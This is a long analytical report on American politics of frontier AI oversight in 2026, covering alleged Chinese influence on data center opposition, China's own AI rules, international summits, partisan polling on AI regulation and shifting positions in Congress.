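OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, gives the most detailed evidence of amplification. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first group wrote comments and made images blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. Its users typed their requests in Simplified Chinese and posed as Americans from various backgrounds, according to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). The second group criticized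 American tariffs and asked for cartoons that showed Trump but left out Xi Jinping.

OpenAI found no evidence that the campaigns had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. They could still be propaganda campaigns without finding an audience, though Global Times' *OpenAI's China-linked ChatGPT accounts claim lacks evidence* quotes a Chinese analyst who treats OpenAI's admission as proof that the accusation was baseless.

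In August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only about 200 of them had posted about AI and energy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta warns that politicians were already inflating the 200 to 200,000. She used to study such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which closed under political pressure, so she has her own quarrel with the administration. She also cites Clemson University researcher Darren Linvill, who reconstructed some of the network's activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

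DiResta explains why it is hard to prove who directed a campaign. A platform can see internet addresses, login times and links between accounts, which may show that a network operates from China but not necessarily who ordered the work. OpenAI traced the data center campaign it found to a private Chinese company that did work for provincial governments, which makes an official role plausible but doesn't show that the leadership in Beijing was involved. Outside researchers should be able to check the findings of both X and OpenAI, because X has not said what the other 199,800 accounts did and both companies need data centers.

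An American socialist group with links to China may have had more effect than the fake accounts. A petition against a $5 billion data center in Landover, Maryland, had 180 signatures before the Party for Socialism and Liberation promoted it in a video, and more than 20,000 later. RedState's *China-Linked Marxist Group Helps Put $5 Billion Maryland Data Center on Ice* (2026) reports that the party shares funding and personnel ties with organizations around Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American in China who supports Beijing. The county has since paused some data center applications for two years.

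The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, counted 21 campaigns involving the party in 14 states and said they had helped stall or block $23.6 billion of investment. But the party's role varied, and that total includes projects that many other people opposed. A Marxist party could also oppose a technology company's building without instructions from Beijing. The woman who started the Landover petition said she had received no money from groups connected to China.

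Andy Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, concedes that groups in Singham's network blocked data centers in one or two places, but finds the evidence of a larger Chinese effect weak. Opposition to data centers is also far too broad for Chinese influence to explain. On 18 July, a group co-founded by the former Tea Party organizer Amy Kremer held 142 protests in 42 states, with the most in Texas.

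On 16 September, two days after Trump's posts, the Justice Department warned that people who act under a foreign government's direction or control must register or notify the authorities, and that failure to do so can mean up to five years in prison. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*, takes this as a threat to opponents of AI, although the warning names no particular protests. The department also promised to respect free speech, according to The Ritz Herald's *Justice Department Warns of Prison Risk for Unregistered Foreign Agents*. Under the standard the department described, an American who agrees with Beijing about data centers is not a foreign agent unless they act under the Chinese government's direction or control.

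### Is Beijing behind the calls for frontier AI oversight?

OpenAI's two cases and the 200 accounts on X concerned electricity, data centers or trade. None of this shows that China promoted testing, audits or powers to halt a release, and neither the administration nor its allies have published any evidence that it did.

The closest thing to such evidence is a public discussion of existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026 with four experts, two of them from China. In June, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the data center debate. Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) reports that his letter mentioned the discussion and noted that one participant taught at Tsinghua University, which has ties to Chinese military research.

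In WIRED's *China Didn't Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026), Sam Lyman, who wrote a Bitcoin Policy Institute report on foreign influence, called Sanders's event with Chinese scientists "such an obvious psyop." But influence operations normally hide their origin, and Sanders invited the scientists openly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the magazine that American and Chinese officials and experts had held similar discussions before. The Chinese scientists may well have said what their government wanted, but that wouldn't explain why American scientists had been making the same arguments for years.

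American intelligence agencies treat China as the main competitor in AI. In their annual assessment in March 2026, they said that China wanted to displace the United States as the leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*, reports that in October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, warned companies about commercial and state-sponsored espionage. Both warnings are about competition and the theft of secrets, which a government could pursue without persuading Americans to support AI audits.

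China's public statements also don't fit the accusation well. Chinese state media applauded the protests against data centers, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *China-Tied Socialist Group Boosted ‘Citizen’ Coalition That Blocked ‘Racist’ Data Center*. But when Dario Amodei called for slower development, the state-run Global Times criticized him, Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reports. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering" the same week. Beijing might publicly attack an idea it secretly encourages, but it had a simpler reason to dislike Amodei, who also wants to cut off China's supply of chips.

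House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would get ahead. His argument doesn't depend on any Chinese plot, and it is a serious objection to an American pause. It is a weaker objection to audits or incident reports, which cost the leading companies little compared with their revenue.

### China's rules and the dialogue with Washington

China regulates its own AI companies more strictly in some respects than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to register them with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The chatbots' answers must also reflect "core socialist values". These rules protect the Communist Party from unwelcome speech and would be a poor model for American oversight, but they show that Beijing accepts some delay at home when it thinks a product is risky.

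In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that AI threatened national security and, according to the Los Angeles Times, could endanger the Communist Party's hold on the country. He seems to have been more worried about the party's survival than humanity's. Even so, a security minister would be unlikely to warn his own side about a danger his government had invented for Americans.

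Trump, by contrast, referred to Xi's opposition to restricting AI in one of the September posts, NDTV Profit reports. We have this only from Trump, who was using it to argue against restrictions. If it is accurate, it supports the worry that China would not join a slowdown, but it doesn't show that Xi started the American campaign for one.

Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Biden and Xi had set a precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue doesn't prove good faith on either side, since governments can negotiate about a danger while each tries to gain from it. But it is an odd step for an administration that considers the danger a hoax that benefits only China.

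### The Chinese charge of containment

Some Chinese commentators make the opposite accusation, that Americans talk about AI safety to hold China back. Experts quoted by the Global Times said that treating AI as a contest over national security turns safety into a geopolitical issue when it should be a reason to cooperate.

Their best evidence is the American controls on chip exports. In October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. Amodei's proposals strengthen the suspicion, since a slowdown with tighter chip controls would preserve the American lead.

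However, American officials justified the controls mainly by citing China's military use of AI, and many supporters of the controls have little interest in AI safety. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, backed a bill to track exported chips as a way of "winning the AI arms race", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. Trump has also allowed the sale of some less advanced chips to China, which is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of containment.

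The rules for frontier developers are even harder to explain as an attempt to contain China, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would mostly bind American companies. Some Chinese scientists are also concerned about AI's risks. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

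China's newspapers have a better case when they write about American propaganda. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives*, in People's Daily, relays a WIRED investigation of Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future. Marketing agencies working for the group offered influencers about $5,000 for a TikTok video with its messages, including a warning that China could take American jobs and children's data. Some influencers did not say who had paid them. The campaign exaggerated the threat from China, but it was run for opponents of strict AI regulation, so it is not evidence that safety advocates are trying to contain China.

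### Bletchley and the spread of governments

In November 2023 Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU were among the signatories of its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Sunak invited China over the objections of his Conservative predecessor, Liz Truss. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, and the AI Safety Institute he set up tested models by agreement with the companies.

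| Government | Politics | Measure | Compulsory duties for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2023) | Conservative | Bletchley summit and AI Safety Institute | No |
| United States (2023) | Democratic | Executive order on AI, with reports on the largest models | Yes, until Trump revoked it in 2025 |
| European Union (2024) | 27 governments of left and right | AI Act | Yes |
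| South Korea (2024) | Conservative president, liberal majority in parliament | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Yes |
| China (2023) | Communist | Registration and security assessment of public chatbots | Only for services offered to the public |

All 27 EU governments backed the AI Act in the final negotiations, including the nationalist governments of Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Giorgia Meloni in Italy. Governments with such different politics are unlikely to all be serving the same party or foreign power, though some may have adopted the idea because it was fashionable.

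Declarations are easy to sign, and by February 2025 the consensus had weakened. At the Paris summit that month, China signed the statement, but the United States and Britain, by then under a Labour government, refused. The Trump administration later removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI institute. But the United States stayed in the international network of government institutes that work on AI testing, alongside eight other countries and the EU, according to the German Marshall Fund.

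## What Republican and Democratic voters think

In polls from 2025 and 2026, more than half of Republicans usually said they wanted more AI rules or stricter ones, though support was often higher among Democrats. This is evidence against the claim that AI regulation is a Democratic agenda, which implies that Republican voters mostly reject it. Republican and Democratic voters differ more on data centers and on working with other countries than on whether AI needs rules.

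Nobody appears to have published polling on the same question from before and after Trump's September posts, so it is unclear whether he changed his supporters' minds. Most voters also cared too little about the issue for it to decide their vote.

### The main polls by party

Universities, news organizations and the Pew Research Center, a nonprofit, ran or commissioned all but one of the polls in the table. The other is from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) summarizes the institute's June report. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox News (2026) polls. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a University of Pennsylvania panel that answered the same questions in late winter and summer. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll*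 (2026) covers only Georgia, but it is one of the few taken after the posts.

The University of Massachusetts figures come from *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025), and Pew's come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The New York Times/Siena figures come from Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). The party figures for the poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC come from *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). Quotation marks in the table show the pollster's own words.

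| Subject | Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Dem. | Rep. | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | University of Massachusetts Amherst | April 2025, national sample | Should government strictly regulate AI? | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Rules for AI | Fox News | 15–18 May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Should rules put protecting the public ahead of innovation? | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Rules for AI | AI Policy Institute | Published June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Does the industry need regulatory guardrails? | 82% | 77% | 5 |
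| Rules for AI | Annenberg | 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adults | Has government done "too little" to regulate AI? | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Rules for AI | Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 7–15 October 2026, 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should government do more, rather than companies regulating themselves? | 82% | 61% | 21 |
| Frontier AI oversight | AI Policy Institute | As above | Should safety tests before release be mandatory? | 72% | 72% | 0 |
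| Worry | University of Massachusetts Amherst | As above | Will AI threaten the future of humanity? | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Worry | Pew | 9–15 June 2025, 5,023 adults | Are you "more concerned than excited"? | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Worry | Annenberg | As above | Will AI's effect on the country be negative? | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Worry | AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, adults | Is AI developing "too fast"? | 76% | 54% | 22 |
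| Data centers | Annenberg | As above | Do you oppose new ones "in your area"? | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Data centers | New York Times/Siena | 8–13 September 2026, 1,503 likely voters | Do you oppose building them? | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| Data centers | Atlanta Journal-Constitution | As above | Do you oppose building more? | 79% | 47% | 32 |

Majorities of both parties favored rules in every question about them. The margin of error for Republicans in Annenberg's survey is about 5.5 points, so the 58 percent result probably reflects a real majority, but the 53 percent result from February and March might not.

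News reports often quote the AI Policy Institute's figures of 82 and 77 percent, which come from its question about guardrails. Almost any rule could count as a guardrail, so a legislator can't infer from the result which bill these voters would support. The 5-point gap between the parties could also be due to chance in a sample of about 1,000.

Eichen and colleagues report that party had no significant effect on support for regulation once they controlled for race, education, ideology and other traits. This overstates how much Republicans and Democrats agree. Most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties from the estimate.

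### Why the gap depends on the question

Annenberg and Fox polled voters a few weeks apart, and Annenberg found a party gap almost four times as large. One likely reason is that Annenberg let people say the government was doing "about the right amount", which 31 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose, while Fox made people choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. Republicans ran the federal government at the time, so answers to Annenberg's question also reflected what people thought of the administration. A Republican who liked both Trump and safety audits could reasonably answer "about the right amount".

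The AI Policy Institute's poll results seem to depend less on its sponsorship than on how vague its questions are. Fox does not campaign for regulation, and its figures nearly match the institute's result on guardrails. When the institute asked about a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models", Republican support was 64 percent, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, which is close to what Annenberg and the Atlanta newspaper found. The institute also reports that 83 percent of Republicans think companies shouldn't build such AI until they can control it, but few people would favor building AI that companies can't control.

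Slanted wording made Republican opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws look 28 points higher in one poll. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, found that 78 percent of Republicans agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". When the poll asked directly about the moratorium, 50 percent of Republicans opposed it and 31 percent supported it, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*.

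Pollsters who mention a cost of regulation usually mention slower innovation. In Gallup's 2025 poll, 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed AI development. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) gave a reason for each side and found less agreement. Fifty-nine percent favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, and 25 percent favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. Slower innovation is an abstract cost, and people might answer differently if asked whether they would wait two more years for a cancer drug.

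**China.** In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults taken two days after Trump's main posts, found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Most also wanted AI development to slow down, which would be compatible with staying ahead only if China slowed down too. Very few wanted it to stop. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of adults called competition with China highly important, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition with China that highly.

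**Trump and the parties.** In the New York Times/Siena poll, 42 percent trusted Republicans more on AI and 40 percent trusted Democrats more. AP-NORC let people answer "neither", and 39 percent did, while 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. In the same poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Those respondents were judging a president who was unpopular generally, and their disapproval doesn't show what they want done about AI.

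Naming politicians in a poll question doesn't always win over their own party's voters. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports on a poll for Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, that asked whether Democratic leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries should work to block Republican efforts to stop state AI laws. Among Democrats, 56 percent said yes, compared with 62 percent of independents.

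**Other countries.** The parties disagree about whether to work with other countries on AI regulation. In a May 2026 Fox poll, six in ten Democrats said the United States should coordinate its regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans said it should act alone. Pew found in March 2025 that 54 percent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the EU to do this than trusted the United States, which may help explain why some Republicans suspect the EU is behind American proposals.

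Even so, Republicans may support a particular agreement. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports that 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats favored working toward a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons. Respondents read a briefing and arguments on both sides before answering. Overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent a year earlier.

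**Federal or state rules.** In early 2026 Annenberg asked who should lead on regulation. The federal government was chosen by 57 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans, and the states by 15 percent of each party. Another 37 percent of Republicans were unsure. In the Common Sense Media poll, which let people choose both, 73 percent chose both. Few voters seem to hold a firm view on preemption, the question that has most divided politicians.

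### Data centers, worry and oversight are separate questions

Annenberg's two survey waves are good evidence that opposition to data centers and support for AI rules can change independently. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose by about 12 points between the waves. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points, and the share who expected AI to harm the country fell by 2.4 points, but both of these changes could be due to chance.

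Democrats and Republicans who oppose data centers also give different reasons. In the New York Times/Siena poll, Democrats mentioned the environment almost twice as often as Republicans, who were more likely to say they distrusted AI in general. Of all opponents, 56 percent wanted limits on construction, not a ban. Michael Fleming, a Democrat in Douglasville, Georgia, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he supported data centers as long as there were rules to protect the community.

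Stan cited a poll in which 47 percent of Republicans opposed data centers to argue against Trump's "hoax" claim. This was fair, because Trump had written in his 19 September post that the hoax began with an attack on data centers. But the poll had no question about AI safety.

Worry about AI is also an imperfect guide to support for rules. In Annenberg's summer wave, 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, but 58 percent said the government had done too little. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want rules for it.

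Question wording can also make the public look more or less worried about AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten adults in a 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year before. In NBC's November exit poll, the figure was two-thirds. The gap may partly reflect differences between voters and adults in general, but Gallup has also let people answer that the harm and the good are equal. When Annenberg offered a middle answer, 35 percent chose it and only 39 percent expected a negative effect.

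There is little independent evidence on how voters in each party view frontier AI oversight. The AP-NORC question about human control comes closest. Most people in both parties said it was highly important for the government to ensure that control, but the question didn't mention measures such as audits, incident reports or a power to halt a release. Most of the polling by party on such measures comes from the AI Policy Institute.

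### Does ideology or perceived risk drive support?

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, they showed people pairs of invented proposals with randomly varied features and asked them to choose one and rate both. One proposal might promote innovation through company self-regulation within a single country, while the other might put safety first under government control and an international agreement. The random variation lets the researchers estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

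Respondents compared proposals for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, about four times the effect of either government control or international scope. The 2,012 American respondents preferred safety to innovation and government to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

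People who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more and had a stronger preference for safety. People who knew more about AI also supported regulation more. Position on a left–right scale made no significant difference to support for regulation or preference for safety. This counts against the idea that people want AI regulation because they are on the left.

It is weaker evidence about American parties, for three reasons. The researchers estimated the effect of ideology across all seven countries together, so the average could hide a divide among Americans. They measured ideology, not party, and the effects of the two can differ on an issue where Trump and Josh Hawley, both Republicans, disagree. Their calculation for overall support also held perceived risk constant. If a Republican heard Trump call the danger a hoax, decided that AI was safe and stopped supporting rules, the calculation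 would attribute the change to perceived risk, even though Trump's statement prompted it.

Ideology did matter in an earlier German survey. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's view of the EU's planned rules and on whether they intended to vote for a left-wing or right-wing party. Voters may therefore divide by party over AI in some countries or periods but not in others.

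### Did the September posts change anyone's mind?

Republicans and Democrats had started to switch positions on AI before the posts. In 2021, Republicans were the more worried party, and only 31 percent of Democrats told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025, the Democratic figure had risen to 51 percent, while the Republican figure had fallen 9 points in two years, to 50 percent. Rutgers University found a fuller reversal in confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and August 2026, that confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans.

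In a daily survey described in *Support for AI Development* (2024), average Republican support for developing AI passed Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election. The paper suggests that people may support powerful new technologies more when their own party holds power. If so, Democratic support could pass Republican support again under a Democratic president.

Pew found a party gap of 1 point in June 2025, and AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points in September 2026. This difference doesn't show that the posts split the public, because Pew asked about people's feelings toward AI and AP-NORC asked about its speed. In January 2026, Democrats were already more likely than Republicans to say that AI was moving too fast, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*.

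The share of people who say AI is moving too fast has been fairly stable across polls. Six in ten voters said so in a Fox poll in January. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent in February, with 16 percent unsure. An Economist/YouGov poll found 71 percent in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and AP-NORC found 64 percent after the posts. These totals could hide a drop in concern among Republicans if Democrats grew more worried at the same time.

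The closest comparisons by party show no such fall. In June and July, 58 percent of Republicans told Annenberg that the government had done too little. In October, 61 percent of Georgia's Republicans wanted it to do more. Republican opposition to data centers was 47 percent both nationally in the week before the posts and in Georgia a month after them. Georgia's Republicans may differ from Republicans nationally, and the polls used different wording, so a drop of several points could have gone unnoticed. But a large, immediate drop in Republican support for AI rules seems unlikely.

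Annenberg could settle the matter by asking the same panel its question a third time. Its summer interviews ended eight weeks before the posts, so it could compare each person's answers from before and after them.

### Experiments with party labels

Polls taken at different times can't separate Trump's influence from everything else that happened that autumn, including OpenAI's canceled release, but an experiment can. Researchers describe the same policy to everyone and tell a randomly chosen group that Trump opposes it. Because the choice is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike. To use invented figures, if 60 percent of Republicans support audits without hearing of his opposition and 45 percent do after hearing of it, mentioning it lowered support by 15 points.

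Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments on an imaginary free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people were told that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. AI is a newer issue than trade, and voters with few settled opinions about it may be at least as easy to influence.

Nobody appears to have published the same test for frontier AI oversight. The nearest is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), which tested whether people would excuse misconduct by their own side. Some participants read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, and others read about Republicans doing so. Learning about the deception increased support for strict rules and for a ban on AI development, but it did not significantly lower people's opinion of the party responsible. In a group of 1,477 people who mostly favored the Republican Party,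 41 percent agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should be "stopped immediately and forbidden for the time being". The study linked the parties to misuse of AI, so it doesn't show how voters respond when a party leader opposes a safety law.

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, showed voters statements by Hawley, Pope Leo XIV and the AI investor Marc Andreessen. *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, the institute's paper, reports that voters agreed more strongly with Hawley and the pope than with Andreessen. But each man made a different argument, so the result doesn't show whether voters were responding to the argument or to the person making it.

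Arguments can change opinion even when they aren't tied to a party. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment. Those who read positive messages became less supportive of regulation. If a short message can do that, a long campaign against AI rules may end the current majority support for them.

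Party already seems to shape opinion on what to do about jobs lost to AI. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which people's party tended to predict their views on the subject. The parties have long disagreed about retraining and financial help for workers, so it's no surprise that voters applied their existing positions to AI. Jacobson and colleagues expected something similar when AI becomes part of an older field of policy. The parties have no such history of disagreement over safety tests for frontier models.

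*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered to run from 21 August to 1 November 2026, randomly assigns people to think about different parts of their identity before they divide $100 among four organizations that deal with AI's consequences. The experiment doesn't use party labels, but its dates happen to span Trump's posts, so the researchers may be able to compare people who took part before and after them.

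### How much AI counts in an election

Less than 1 percent of likely voters told the New York Times/Siena poll that AI or data centers would be the most important issue in their vote. Exit poll results seem quite different. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. NBC's exit poll had a similar result for AI and data centers together, and Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy.

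Voters could name many major factors in their vote, and roughly nine in ten named government corruption, about the same share as named the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). When voters had to pick a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, though immigration came second among those who backed Republicans. Both exit poll questions also mentioned data centers, so they are poor evidence that voters want Congress to regulate frontier models.

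Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed having a data center in their community, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. CBS says opposition to data centers benefited Democrats because most people who opposed them voted Democratic, but many of those people would have done so anyway. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, who both won, made data centers central to their campaigns, but the exit poll can't show how many votes that gained them.

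It is also doubtful that voters will act on what they tell pollsters. In the Demand Progress poll, 61 percent of Democrats said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to block state AI laws. Saying so in December did not commit them to anything, and in November they may have to choose between that Democrat and a Republican who also wants to block the laws.

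Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI. Dean Ball, the lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said in May that most Republican voters rejected the idea that no regulation was best, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). But Republican legislators risk little by voting against AI rules as long as those voters care more about prices and immigration.

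## How positions in Congress changed from 2023 to 2026

As of 4 December 2026, neither chamber of Congress appears to have held a floor vote on any bill for frontier AI oversight, so members have hardly tested whether voters would punish them for voting against AI rules. The evidence of members' positions comes from the bills they sponsor, their statements and the negotiations they join.

The parties worked together on AI in 2023 and 2024, though seldom on frontier models. Their positions diverged after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In 2026, small groups from both parties proposed detailed rules for frontier developers. Republicans wrote or co-wrote most of these proposals, but those Republicans are a small part of their party in Congress.

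### Joint work in 2023 and 2024

In September 2023 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a short framework for a law, based on their hearings. Companies building the most sophisticated general-purpose models would have needed a license from an independent oversight body. People harmed by AI could have sued the developer, and the United States would have limited exports of advanced AI technology to China. Hawley, a conservative Republican, was endorsing a license requirement, which is stricter than what most of the bipartisan bills of 2026 contain. The framework was only an outline, though, and the Senate never voted on it.

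Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and a small group of senators from both parties held nine closed-door forums with technology executives and other guests. In 2024 the group published a report that recommended spending at least $32 billion on developing AI and on safeguards, according to WFTV. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the report contained little about guardrails. They argue that without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood why Congress needed to act. They had asked Schumer for public hearings in June 2023, so they are also defending their own advice. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

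Democrats held the Senate and the presidency in 2023 and 2024, and Schumer decided which bills reached the Senate floor. If frontier AI oversight had been a party project, we would expect him to have held at least one vote on it, and he didn't. He may have thought a vote was pointless, since a bill also needed Republican votes in the Senate and the approval of a Republican House, but parties often hold votes they expect to lose on issues they want to campaign on.

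Mitt Romney's group introduced its bill in December 2024, about two weeks before the end of that two-year Congress, when all unfinished bills expire.

House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, launched an AI task force in February 2024 with 12 members from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Jay Obernolte chaired it, and the California Democrat Ted Lieu was co-chair. On 17 December the task force published a 253-page report with 66 findings. NOTUS and Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* count 85 recommendations, but a passage quoted in Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024) gives 89. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that it was "a really fun experience" and that all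 24 members had co-sponsored the ideas.

The task force is weak evidence of bipartisan support for regulating frontier models, though people who miss the bipartisanship of those years often cite it. The leaders chose 12 members from each party, so the even split doesn't show how many Republicans wanted regulation. The Republican members could sign the report without agreeing to audits of frontier developers, because it mostly favored letting existing agencies handle AI in their own fields. Its 15 chapters covered subjects from farming to health care, and none was devoted to catastrophic risk.

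Its leaders, Obernolte and Lieu, kept working together. In April 2026 they introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, which combines more than 20 earlier proposals. Both also support a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. By late November neither bill had reached markup, when a committee amends a bill and votes on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

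### What the NOTUS survey measured

The best evidence of a party split in Congress is the survey that Anusha Mathur of NOTUS published in June 2026. She collected members' public statements and the AI bills they had sponsored, and found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members as generally positive about AI, generally critical, or mixed. She counted 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, which adds up to 255, so one of her figures must be slightly off. She then emailed every member to check her classifications, and adjusted the groups after ten members gave interviews and 38 sent statements.

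| | Generally positive about AI | Generally critical of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Nearly 70% | Less than 15% |
| Democrats | Less than 15% | Nearly 60% |
| Party gap | More than 50 points | More than 40 points |

Both gaps are much wider than any that pollsters found among voters, although no pollster sorted voters this way. The Republicans who replied mostly wanted government to stay out. Tom McClintock of California wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better", and Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue". But none of the Republicans Mathur talked to opposed all regulation.

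She described her method as "inherently subjective" and warned that the statements she found might not fully capture a member's views. She added that very few members support or oppose AI unconditionally. Her sample leaves out more than half of Congress, including everyone who had said too little to classify.

Mathur's emails may have made the parties look less divided than their public statements did. The dozen Democrats she moved out of the critical group were about 9 percent of the Democrats in her sample. Without that change, nearly 70 percent of Democrats would have counted as critical, which almost mirrors the Republican result. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its boss listed as *more* positive. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that one possible reason for the Democrats' caution was the large amount of money the AI industry was putting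 into the election.

Mathur did the survey only once, so it can't show when the parties moved apart. For the timing, she relies on what Beyer and Seth Magaziner, the Rhode Island Democrat who blamed Trump's hands-off approach, remember. Their account fits Trump's change of policy in 2025. Vince Fong, a California Republican, also told her that the president's leadership was "critical", though he meant it as praise.

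#### A view of AI is not a view of frontier oversight

Mathur was likely to class members as critical of AI if they sponsored a bill to preserve state AI laws or made a remark like one by Ron Wyden of Oregon about Americans' privacy. She treated an article by Mike Lee of Utah on faster permits for AI infrastructure as a sign of a positive view. These are reasonable ways to measure attitudes to AI, but they don't show whether a member wants the government to test frontier models.

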